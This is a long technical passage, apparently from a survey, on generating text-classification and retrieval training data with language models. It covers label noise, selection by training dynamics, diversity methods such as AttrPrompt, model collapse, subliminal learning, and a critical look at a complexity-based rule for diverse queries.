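Models released since then follow instructions much better than GPT2-XL. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) generated data with open Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. For SST-5, a dataset of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale, they still chose the label before generating the text. They prompted the model for 20 reviews of one grade, such as "very positive", and gave the typical length.

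They then trained RoBERTa on the data and recorded the probability pₜ it gave to each example's label at T points during training. Three measures, originally devised for human-labelled data, summarise these records:

confidence = (1/T) × Σ pₜ

variability = the standard deviation of the pₜ

correctness = the share of the T points at which the label was the model's first choice

Suppose that the model memorises a mislabelled review late in training, and gives its label probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 as training proceeds. With two possible labels, the review's confidence is 0.45, its variability 0.27 and its correctness 0.25. A clear, correctly labelled review might have a confidence of 0.95 and a correctness of 1. But a correctly labelled review that is difficult can produce the same numbers as the mislabelled one, so the measures can only show which labels might be wrong.

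For film reviews and emotions in tweets, most of the generated datasets were easier to learn than the human ones. For the tweets, the largest Gemma model produced no examples in the hardest region. Lago and colleagues also tried prompts with easy, ambiguous and hard examples, and one that asked for ambiguous texts, but none of these changed the measures consistently. When another model replaced RoBERTa, some generated examples became easier and others harder, while human examples showed no such pattern.

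Easy training data produced weak classifiers. On SST-5, RoBERTa scored at most 44.1% when trained on generated data, compared with 58.1% when trained on the same amount of human data. Part of the gap may exist because the border between "positive" and "very positive" is a matter of opinion.

To test selection, Lago and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one third of each dataset, chosen in different ways. The table gives accuracy on SST-5 in percent:

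| Source of the data | All examples | Random third | Highest confidence | Highest correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 43.0 | 17.6 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.4 | 37.0 | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.3 | 38.7 | 19.9 | 42.4 |
| People | 58.1 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 59.3 |

The two scores of 17.6 probably come from failed training. Both models scored exactly 20.0% on Yelp reviews, which is what a model would score if it gave every review the same grade and the five grades were equally common. Such failures make small differences in the table unreliable.

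Still, selecting by confidence did badly with three of the four generators, much as it did on Amazon and Yelp in the SunGen experiments. Selecting by correctness was safer but beat the full dataset only with Gemma. Correctness worked better on emotions in tweets, where it beat the full dataset with three of the four generators and raised the score for Qwen's data from 40.8 to 49.0. Someone with data generated by a current model has little reason to discard two thirds of it without first testing the result on real examples.

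A few real labelled examples also allow a more direct filter. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler (2026) turns texts into vectors and keeps the generated ones that lie close to real examples of their class. Generated texts still sometimes landed among those of another class. Across 13 datasets, the method beat SMOTE by 2.6 points. SMOTE creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the filter and how much from using a language model.

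### One model writes and a stronger one labels

Text that drifts from its prompt does no harm if the label is based on the finished text. In *SynthLLM*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana separated writing from labelling to build Farsi training data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second text follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

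The first text in each pair was a passage from BBC news in Farsi. A small model, mT5-base, summarised each passage, and GPT-4o-mini then labelled the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A faithful summary follows from its passage, so the neutral and contradiction pairs came from summaries with mistakes, which usually add something new or contradict the passage. Panahi and colleagues therefore deliberately chose a summariser that was fluent but not the best available. This gave about 65,000 entailment, 33,000 neutral and 18,000 contradiction pairs, which they cut down to a balanced set of 50,000.

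They also give cost as a reason for using a small model to write the summaries, but its useful mistakes are a better reason. At the 0.15 USD per million tokens they quote, labelling 100,000 pairs of about 250 tokens each with GPT-4o-mini costs less than 4 USD, and having it write the summaries as well would not have been expensive.

GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 77% of the examples in ParsiNLU, an existing human-labelled dataset. On 600 of the new pairs, it agreed with human annotators 72.6% of the time, with 78.9% agreement on well-written pairs and 62.1% on poorly written or vague ones. The summaries labelled as contradictions were the least fluent, so the errors are probably spread unevenly across the classes.

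In one disputed pair, the passage reports that railway services will return to normal from Wednesday morning, and the summary adds that this will happen in Isfahan. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pair entailment, while the annotators labelled it neutral because the passage names no city. The annotators had instructions to rely only on the text, but GPT-4o-mini's prompt did not include this rule, so a better prompt might have avoided some of the disagreements.

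Panahi and colleagues then trained classifiers based on mT5-base and tested them on ParsiNLU:

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 750 human-labelled pairs | 38.1 |
| 50,000 generated pairs | 52.9 |
| Both, mixed together | 54.8 |
| Human-labelled pairs first, then generated ones | 56.4 |
| Generated pairs first, then human-labelled ones | 61.1 |

Always answering "entailment" would score 36.5%, so the classifier learned almost nothing from 750 pairs alone. Training on the same 750 pairs after the generated pairs added 8 points. The order matters, perhaps because a final stage on cleaner labels corrects some of what the model learned from the wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the first 10,000 to 20,000 generated pairs.

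The choice of labeller mattered less. Labels from Aya-23-35B, an open model, matched GPT-4o-mini's on only 62% of the pairs, and those from a small specialised classifier matched on 55%. Classifiers trained on the three sets of labels still performed about equally well after the final human-labelled stage, though their results differed visibly without it. GPT-4o-mini itself scored 75% on the same test, 14 points more than the best classifier trained on its labels.

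## AttrPrompt: attributes in the prompt against repetitive text

Reweighting and relabelling can repair wrong labels, but neither can add kinds of text that the generator never wrote. A generator that receives the same prompt many times tends to repeat itself. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation between requests. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%.

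### Why one prompt yields similar texts

A model has no record of its earlier calls, so it draws from the same probabilities each time it is called with the same prompt. If a story about the federal budget has a 0.9 probability of being set in Washington, 1,000 calls for such a story will produce about 900 set there. An idea with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in those 1,000 calls. As the collection grows, a new text is more likely to repeat something already in it, even though the model's probabilities stay the same.

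The training that turns a language model into an assistant narrows its output further. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. They had each version answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the chat version, training on example answers removed 38% of the original diversity. Preference tuning, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, removed another 23%, and a final stage that rewards good answers removed 5%, which left 34%. In the version that reasons before answering, the example answers alone removed 62%, probably because they came from only two other models. Preference tuning is therefore one of several causes and not always the largest.

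One reason it narrows output is that annotators tend to prefer conventional text even when both answers are equally correct, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports. Another is that the tuning can exaggerate a modest majority, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that the model originally gave both the same probability. A constant β controls how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. With β = 0.1, the ideal result of the standard method is a model whose odds of writing A instead of B are:

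(0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

Using several generators may not reduce repetition much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined those results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, and that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

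### Measuring repetition

The simplest measure of variety is vocabulary size, the number of different words in a dataset. Self-BLEU, which comes from *Texygen* (2018), also takes word order into account. BLEU is a machine translation score for how many words and word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it to each text in a collection S, with all the others as references, and averages the results:

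self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, all texts in S except s)

Here it is for three restaurant complaints, counting single words and pairs of neighbouring words:

| Complaint | Words found in the others | Pairs found in the others | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter was rude | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71 |
| The waiter was slow | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.71 |
| The soup was cold | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

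The average is 0.47. Three identical sentences would score 1, so a lower score means more varied sentences. But replacing the third complaint with "Our server had no manners" would leave the score at 0.47, even though the new sentence repeats the first complaint in other words.

Average pairwise similarity, the mean cosine between the vectors of all pairs of texts, addresses this weakness. The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. When Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 write stories, tuning raised a score for varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who only counts words could mistake such a dataset for a varied one.

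### A random combination for every text

In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) use a program to choose what should vary in the prompt. Their plain prompt asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for a *New York Times* article of a given class, such as "federal budget". Their method, AttrPrompt, adds a subtopic, a location, a style and a length.

To find the attributes, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo what matters in determining the topic of a news article and picked the best suggestions themselves. They chose the possible values of each attribute in the same way. For news, there are six continents, five styles, such as opinion piece or investigative report, and two lengths. The subtopics differ from class to class. Yu and colleagues count 600 combinations per class, which implies ten subtopics:

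10 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 600

A subtopic suggested for one class can also fit another. For "economy", GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which also fits "international business". AttrPrompt therefore uses the model to list the five classes most similar to each class, and drops any attribute value that relates to one of them. It then draws a random combination of attribute values for each text.

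Yu and colleagues tested this on four datasets with 23 to 50 classes: news articles, Amazon reviews by type of product, Reddit posts and questions from Stack Exchange. They generated as many texts as each human training set contains, from 9,000 to 27,000. The first three rows show vocabulary size, and the last three show the average similarity of texts within a class:

| | News | Amazon | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
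|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, plain prompt | 20,600 | 11,600 | 19,900 | 13,300 |
| Words, AttrPrompt | 21,400 | 14,000 | 25,400 | 17,800 |
| Words, human texts | 70,800 | 44,700 | 50,800 | 52,300 |
| Similarity, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Similarity, AttrPrompt | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Similarity, human texts | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

AttrPrompt closed 37% to 71% of the gap to human texts in within-class similarity, but only 2% to 18% of the gap in vocabulary. Average similarity across all classes rose slightly for Amazon and from 0.14 to 0.18 for news. This may be because every class draws from the same continents and styles, so a tennis report from Asia has something in common with a budget report from Asia.

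### Accuracy and cost

The task model was BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| | News | Amazon | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, used directly | 74.2 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 44.7 |
| BERT, plain prompt | 75.5 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| BERT, AttrPrompt without the filter | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| BERT, AttrPrompt | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
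| BERT, human data | 83.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 67.6 |

AttrPrompt beat the plain prompt by 6 to 10 points, and the filter accounts for 1 to 4 of those points. Human data was still far better on three of the four datasets, even though the test favoured the generated data. It did so because the test sets and the generated sets have equal numbers of texts in each class, while the human training sets are very uneven. In the Stack Exchange set, the largest class has almost 1,300 times as many examples as the smallest.

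This imbalance probably also explains why adding AttrPrompt's texts to the human data raised accuracy on Stack Exchange by 9 points, since adding texts from the plain prompt raised it by 7. On the other three datasets, AttrPrompt's texts raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

Variety itself seems to matter, not just the choice of good attribute values. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute at a single value, accuracy usually fell. When they combined the best value of each attribute into one prompt, the result was clearly worse than with random combinations.

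SunGen's weights, which helped with film reviews, made little difference on the news and Amazon datasets. BERT trained with these weights on texts from the plain prompt reached 75.8% on news and 54.3% on Amazon. With the same method on AttrPrompt's texts, it reached 81.7% and 63.9%. Repetition was therefore a bigger problem than wrong labels on these two datasets. With 23 or more classes, a classifier has to learn many fine distinctions, and a few stock texts per class cover little of what each class contains.

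Generating a thousand texts cost 0.65 to 0.77 USD with the plain prompt and 0.84 to 1.05 USD with AttrPrompt. Having GPT-3.5 Turbo classify a thousand texts cost 2.11 to 5.44 USD. AttrPrompt matched or beat the plain prompt on all four datasets with 5% of the budget. For news, the plain prompt's 9,000 articles cost 6.84 USD. Five percent of that is 34 cents, enough for about 325 AttrPrompt articles, or a dozen per class. The saving is trivial, but the comparison shows that thousands of the plain prompt's repetitive articles did little to improve the classifier.

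### Bias from the generator

The repetitive text is also skewed toward some regions. Yu and colleagues estimated with a classifier that 68% of the news articles from the plain prompt were about North America and 0.7% were about Africa. All three examples they print for "federal budget" begin with "Washington D.C."

Some of this imbalance is realistic, because real *New York Times* articles also cover North America more than other regions. But the regional balance of the generated articles sometimes differs from the newspaper's. The plain prompt produced more tennis articles about Oceania than about North America, while real tennis articles are more often about North America.

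AttrPrompt spreads its articles fairly evenly over the continents because the program picks the continent at random. This removes the generator's bias but doesn't reproduce the newspaper's actual mix. A classifier trained on the plain prompt's articles has to be tested separately on African news to find out whether it does worse there, because an average accuracy score cannot show this.

### Other ways to vary the prompt

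When a prompt asks for several texts in one call, the generator has the earlier texts in its context as it writes each new one. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that this method lowered pairwise similarity by 22% to 28% and raised classifiers' F1 scores by 6 to 44 points. Automatically rewriting the prompt to maximise diversity was riskier, raising scores by 32.5 points on one task but lowering them by 4.5 and 7.8 points on two others.

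Lingo and Chhajer's program stores every accepted idea, lists recent ones in the next prompt and rejects new ones that are too similar. None of its ideas were near-duplicates, compared with 5.6% of those from the plain prompt. But this is true almost by definition, because the program rejects ideas at the same similarity threshold that defines a near-duplicate.

Including a real document in the prompt also adds variety. *SynthesizRR* (2024) retrieves a different document for each text, and the resulting datasets mention a much wider range of people, places and organisations than those from ordinary few-shot prompts. Describing an imagined author in the prompt, similar to the searchers in Qwen3 Embedding, has a more limited effect. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that imagined authors made wording more varied only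 with larger generators, and that detailed descriptions added no noticeable variety.

The best attribute to vary depends on the task. For classifiers that recognise what a customer wants, *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that varying the style helped more than varying the topic. Classifiers trained on its generated data reached 86% to 93% of the accuracy of those trained on human-labelled data.

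### More variety, more wrong labels

A developer can also make the generator choose less likely words without changing the prompt. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) tested two ways of doing this with GPT-3 on eight classification tasks. One was to raise the temperature from 0.3 to as much as 1.3, which makes improbable tokens appear more often. The other was logit suppression, which counts the tokens generated so far and makes the 100 most frequent ones less probable.

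Both methods made the texts more varied and the labels less accurate, and logit suppression affected the labels more. Greater variety can make labels less accurate. For example, negative film reviews often contain words like "boring" and "bad", so if the program suppresses these words, the next "negative" review may not be negative.

BERT classifiers trained on 5,600 to 6,900 texts per task still improved with either method, but using both was about as good as raising the temperature alone. Using both raised average accuracy by 9.4 points over using neither. After Chung and colleagues corrected all the labels, this gain was 17.8 points. Correcting the labels alone raised accuracy by 14.4 points for classifiers trained on the most varied data.

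Correcting 180 labels per dataset was enough for the average classifier to outperform GPT-3 prompted with a few examples. Small classifiers trained on these corrections then relabelled the rest of each dataset.

However, a classifier trained on real labelled data corrected these labels in place of a human for seven of the eight tasks, and GPT-3 did so for the eighth. The numbers are therefore estimates of what human correction could achieve. A developer with enough real data to train such a classifier would have little need for generated data.

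Removing texts that did not belong to the task brought no consistent gain. One of the researchers read 360 texts per task. In a dataset of emotions in tweets, 21% were off-topic or fitted no label, compared with under 4% in each of the other seven datasets. The researchers trained a filter on these judgements and tested it on four tasks, but three of them had few such texts to remove. Chung and colleagues also suspect that the filter discarded useful examples close to the border between two classes. Correcting a label instead of removing the text keeps the variety that the text adds.

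### Health posts that did not help

Yamagishi and Nakamura (2024), in *UTRad-NLP at #SMM4H 2024*, report a failure from a competition on health-related social media posts. One task was to recognise tweets in which parents report that their child has ADHD, autism, delayed speech or asthma, and the other was to recognise posts that reveal the writer's exact age. Fewer than a third of the training examples in both tasks were positive, so they had GPT-4 write 1,000 more for each. They sent the prompt 100 times with five randomly chosen examples per label, asked for ten posts each time and set the temperature to 0.

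| | F1 without generated posts | F1 with generated posts |
|---|---|---|
| Child's disorder | 0.924 | 0.933 |
| Exact age | 0.936 | 0.923 |

Changes of about a point in opposite directions suggest that the generated posts made no real difference. In a plot of their vectors, the generated posts formed tight clusters, while the real posts spread widely. The thousand generated posts about children contained 2,522 different words, against 5,001 in a thousand real positive posts. All three generated posts about age that Yamagishi and Nakamura print mention a birthday and end with a hashtag. A classifier learns little from them about a post that mentions the writer's age in passing.

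Yamagishi and Nakamura plausibly blame the lack of diversity, but they did not test a more varied set. They already had more than 2,000 real positive examples per task, and Li, Bonatti and colleagues gained little from generated data once they had 1,000 real examples, so even varied posts might not have helped much.

### Replacing a tenth of the real data

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied the proportion of generated data. They trained language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts and to complete short stories. They measured test loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the human-written answer or ending. Replacing 10% of the real examples with generated ones, while keeping the total fixed at 20,000 or slightly more, raised the loss on both tasks.

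The likely reasons differ. The generated questions and answers were generally close to the real ones but covered only a small part of their range. The generated stories were more varied than the real ones, as measured by the share of distinct five-word sequences, but differed from them systematically, for example in length. Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, was 2.5 to 3.0 for the stories and only about 0.01 for the questions.

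To find out whether generated data does harm, one has to add it to the real data, because replacing real examples can only show that generated ones are less useful. Zhu and colleagues added generated data to about 2,000 real examples per task. Generated stories raised the loss. Generated questions lowered it, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again when the questions made up about 80% of the data. Variety therefore helps only if the added texts resemble those the model will process in use.

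### One round of generation is not model collapse

All these losses come from a single step, where a generator writes data and another model learns from it. Model collapse is a decline over repeated rounds, where each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose that 1% of restaurant complaints are about a wrong bill. A random sample of 100 complaints then has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of these. A model trained on such a sample may never write a complaint about a wrong bill, and later models would then have no examples to learn from.

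*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that performance tends towards collapse when each round's output replaces the real data, but not when it is added to the real data and all earlier output. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the loop over generations as its defining feature. A classifier or reranker does not create this loop because it does not write training data for a successor.

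### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also transmit a trait unrelated to its content, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment, in which a model instructed to love cats continues lists of numbers, a program discards everything except three-digit numbers, and a second model trained on these lists then names cats as its favourite animal more often. Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires a shared base model, because training on the first model's output then moves the second model's parameters in a similar direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), numbers written by a Qwen model led the same Qwen model to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning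 Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some between small models with different starting parameters, though it was usually far weaker. The models share a base model when a developer prompts Llama 3.1 8B to write reviews and then trains a copy of it to classify them, but not when GPT-3.5 Turbo writes examples for BERT. Even with a shared base model, Nief and colleagues saw the effect only when they trained a small set of added parameters, whereas Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained the whole model. Using a different base model does not fully prevent transfer either, because other experiments have passed traits between model families through ordinary prose, which makes up most generated training data.

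## Several queries for each document

AttrPrompt varies the texts across a whole dataset. In search, when the generator writes several queries for a single document, those queries can also repeat one another. GenQ used five queries per document and *Promptagator* used eight.

The best number depends on the size of the collection. For GPL, Wang and colleagues trained retrievers on 1 to 50 generated queries per passage (nDCG@10, times 100):

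| Collection | Passages | 1 query | 5 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,200 | 61.7 | 64.7 | 67.9 |
| FiQA | 57,600 | 31.5 | 32.8 | 33.5 |
| Robust04 | 528,200 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 40.6 |

With one query per passage, SciFact supplies only 5,200 training examples, so extra queries add a lot. Robust04 supplies a hundred times as many, and the retriever scored higher with 50,000 of the passages (42.5) than with the full collection (41.3).

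Adding queries usually also adds variety, so a table like this cannot separate the two effects. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* used Llama 3.1 8B to write six types of query for each passage: questions, claims, titles, keywords and two versions of ordinary search queries. A mixture of all six, cut down to the size of a single type, trained a worse retriever than the best single type on all six test sets. The full mixture beat the best single type on five of the six. On FiQA, the best single type scored 43.0, the small mixture 41.9 and the full mixture 45.4. The benefit therefore came mainly from having more queries. Mixing types is still a sensible precaution for a developer who can't tell in advance which type will work, since keywords alone scored only 37.4 on FiQA.

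### One document, several different questions

*Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval* (Feng et al., 2026), first posted as *The Wisdom of Many Queries*, kept the number of queries fixed and changed their variety. Feng and colleagues call it the first systematic study of several queries per document. They also write that earlier methods generated only one, but Promptagator generated eight and the GPL experiment tried up to 50.

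Feng and colleagues' example document introduces Results-Based Accountability (RBA), a method that communities use to improve the lives of families. Three calls with a few-shot prompt produced one question in three wordings, because the generator imitated the same examples each time. Their own prompt has no examples, and the generator writes all the queries in one call. The prompt lists the formats to use, including "what", "how" and "why" questions, keyword searches, statements and comparisons, and requires each query to cover different information. For the RBA document, this produced different questions.

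To measure the difference, they had a reranker compare queries written for the same document. With three queries per document, it rated 78% of query pairs as similar for the InPars prompt and 10% for the new prompt.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote 1 to 20 queries for each of 8,000 or 80,000 MS MARCO passages. In the "diverse" condition, it received the prompt with the list of formats. In the "paraphrase" condition, it was prompted to find the one main question the document answers and reword it. Both conditions used the same number of documents and queries, so quantity could not explain a difference in the results.

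GPT-4o-mini did not follow the paraphrase prompt well. Its queries for the RBA document include "What is RBA and how does it benefit communities?" and "How can RBA create better job opportunities?", which need different answers. The reranker rated about 50% of the pairs in the paraphrase condition as similar, compared with 4% in the diverse one, so the experiment compares moderate variety with high variety. The paraphrase queries are also "what" and "how" questions, while the diverse queries mix formats, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of content.

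### Results with five queries per document

The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for the retriever Contriever after training on 8,000 documents with five queries each. BRIGHT is a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, many with very long queries. Multi-hop questions need information from more than one passage.

| Test | Paraphrases | Diverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL, average of 2 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
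| BEIR, average of 14 | 41.2 | 40.7 |
| BRIGHT, average of 12 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Multi-hop questions, average of 4 | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| of these, NovelHopQA | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| of these, 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.3 | 63.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse queries help on tasks unlike the training data, but diverse queries did slightly worse on BEIR, which consists of such tasks. The gain on multi-hop questions comes mostly from NovelHopQA. The average gain on the other three multi-hop benchmarks was only half a point.

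With one query per document, the order on NovelHopQA reverses, with the paraphrase prompt scoring 54.3 and the diverse prompt 50.3. Feng and colleagues always took the first queries from the generated list. The first paraphrase restates the document's main question, while the first diverse query may concern any detail, so on its own it is probably a worse summary of the document. Four more paraphrases lowered the score by 2 points, while four more diverse queries raised it by about 12. This fits the suspicion of Gwon and colleagues that near-identical queries make a retriever overfit.

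Variety lowered scores the most on TREC-DL, where the test queries come from the same source as MS MARCO's. Training on human queries gave a score of 57.5, compared with 56.3 for queries from the InPars prompt and about 53 to 54 for diverse queries. Bing users' questions seldom look like the statements and comparisons in the diverse set, so the added variety makes the training queries less like the test queries. Increasing the number of diverse queries per document from one to 20 lowered the score from 51.5 to 44.4.

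A developer with a fixed number of training pairs also has to choose between more documents and more queries for each. Feng and colleagues divided 80,000 pairs in different ways, again with Contriever:

| Documents × diverse queries | TREC-DL | BEIR | BRIGHT | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 × 1 | 52.9 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 52.8 |
| 16,000 × 5 | 48.7 | 41.1 | 9.3 | 52.3 |
| 4,000 × 20 | 45.7 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 51.5 |

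Generating five queries for each of 16,000 documents worked about as well as generating one for each of 80,000, except on TREC-DL. Feng and colleagues put the generator's cost at 20% of what it would be with one query per call, because each call yields five. The actual saving is smaller, because the generator reads fewer documents but still writes 80,000 queries.

### A rule based on counting words

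Feng and colleagues attribute the differences between benchmarks to the complexity of the test queries. They estimate complexity by counting content words, the words left after removing common ones such as "the" and "of". According to their Complexity-Diversity Principle, diverse training queries help when the test queries have many content words. They recommend diverse queries above an average of 10 content words, advise against them below 7 and suggest testing them for averages in between.

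Training a retriever on different queries for the same document should make it rely less on any single shared word. The reasoning is that the retriever can match a short query to its document through one or two distinctive terms alone, but has to match the overall meaning of a longer query, in which several words together define what is being sought.

These are the gains from using diverse queries instead of paraphrases, in points. RetroMAE is another retriever of about the same size as Contriever.

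| Benchmark | Content words per query | Contriever, 5 queries | Contriever, 20 queries | RetroMAE, 5 queries | RetroMAE, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelHopQA | 11.6 | +9.9 | +10.4 | +9.7 | +9.2 |
| MuSiQue | 8.6 | +0.5 | −2.0 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 8.6 | +4.0 | +3.4 | +5.7 | −0.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 6.3 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −1.0 | −7.2 |

Feng and colleagues calculated the correlation between content words and gain for 14 such comparisons, some of which were between several diverse queries and a single query. All the correlations were at least 0.95, and 12 were statistically significant.

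This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation is calculated from only four benchmarks. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a correlation calculated from four points is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it has a 5% chance of being above 0.95 or below −0.95. The 14 comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same four benchmarks, two similar retrievers and overlapping sets of queries. The recommendation for more than 10 content words is based only on NovelHopQA, and the recommendation for fewer than 7 is based only on 2WikiMultihopQA.

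One of the study's checks contradicts the rule. With Mistral-7B as the generator, diverse queries beat paraphrases on all four benchmarks, which Feng and colleagues count as confirmation. But the gain was largest on 2WikiMultihopQA (2.2 points) and smallest on NovelHopQA (0.7), and its correlation with content words across the four benchmarks is −0.91.

BRIGHT also fits the rule poorly. Its psychology and sustainable living queries average 46 and 48 content words, far above the threshold. Yet when the number of diverse queries per document rose from one to five, Contriever's score fell from 13.4 to 11.3 on psychology and from 7.9 to 6.8 on sustainable living. Feng and colleagues limit their thresholds to multi-hop questions, which avoids this problem but leaves the rule supported only by the four benchmarks it was based on.

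Counting words is also a crude way to measure complexity, as they acknowledge. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives this example from 2WikiMultihopQA: "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" The question has seven content words. Replacing "La La Land" with "Tenet" would reduce the count to five without making the question simpler.

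### What else sets NovelHopQA apart

For *NovelHopQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) took passages from 83 novels and had GPT-4o write all the questions. To make a question with several steps, their program added another paragraph that mentions the same character or object, and GPT-4o rewrote the question to draw on both. They repeated this for up to four paragraphs. The passages in Feng and colleagues' version average 2,336 characters, compared with 289 to 524 on the other three benchmarks. A long passage leaves more to ask about, so a retriever trained on several different questions per document may have an advantage on *NovelHopQA* regardless of the question's length.

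The benchmark's questions also come from GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training queries. Gupta and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's habits may have shaped the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the diverse queries and the paraphrases, so this would favour the diverse queries only if they resembled GPT-4o's questions more closely. That possibility is worth testing because the gain was much smaller with Mistral's queries.

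2WikiMultihopQA differs in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues filled hand-written question templates with names and facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. A question such as "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" names the person whose article the retriever has to find first, so matching the name is often enough for that step. The fixed templates also look more like the paraphrases than like the keywords or statements.

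Finding the right passage in the novels requires matching more than a name. For the question "What is Leopold Bloom accused of being?", from *Ulysses*, a Contriever model trained on one query per document returned a passage in which Bloom speaks. The model trained on three diverse queries per document returned the passage in which a crier calls him a "dynamitard". Of the 4,345 test questions, there were 522 for which only the three-query model ranked the right passage first, and 187 for which only the one-query model did.

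In 87% of the 522 cases, the one-query model had picked a passage from the right novel. Feng and colleagues infer from this that it had learned to match superficial features such as names. They may be right, but each novel has about 50 passages, many of them about the same characters, so a wrong passage from the right book is the most natural mistake for any retriever.

The question about Bloom has only three content words, fewer than the one about Lincoln. The other three examples in Feng and colleagues' figure are also short. Four chosen examples cannot refute the rule. A better test would be to compare short and long questions within NovelHopQA, where the passages and the question writer stay the same.

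### Giving longer queries more weight

Feng and colleagues also applied the rule to existing training data. Content-word weighting makes an example count more in training if its query has more content words. Unlike SunGen's weights, these need no extra training, only a word count. They tested the method on 80,000 human-labelled MS MARCO pairs with one query each:

| Retriever | TREC-DL | BEIR | BRIGHT | Multi-hop |
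|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 57.5 → 55.9 | 40.4 → 41.4 | 7.1 → 7.6 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| RetroMAE | 56.3 → 55.2 | 38.5 → 41.3 | 6.3 → 6.5 | 51.2 → 50.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6B | 54.7 → 54.0 | 42.2 → 42.4 | 10.2 → 10.7 | 49.2 → 48.6 |

Feng and colleagues derived the rule from multi-hop questions, but on such questions weighting helped only Contriever, and most of that gain again came from NovelHopQA. The results were more encouraging on BEIR, where Contriever improved on 13 of the 14 datasets. The largest gains were on SciFact, Climate-FEVER and ArguAna, which are three of the four datasets with the most content words per query.

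Query length would be a simpler explanation than complexity, since most MS MARCO queries are short and the weights shift training towards the longer queries typical of those three datasets. This would also explain the losses on TREC-DL, whose queries average three or four content words. Weighting by query length alone would show whether counting content words adds anything.

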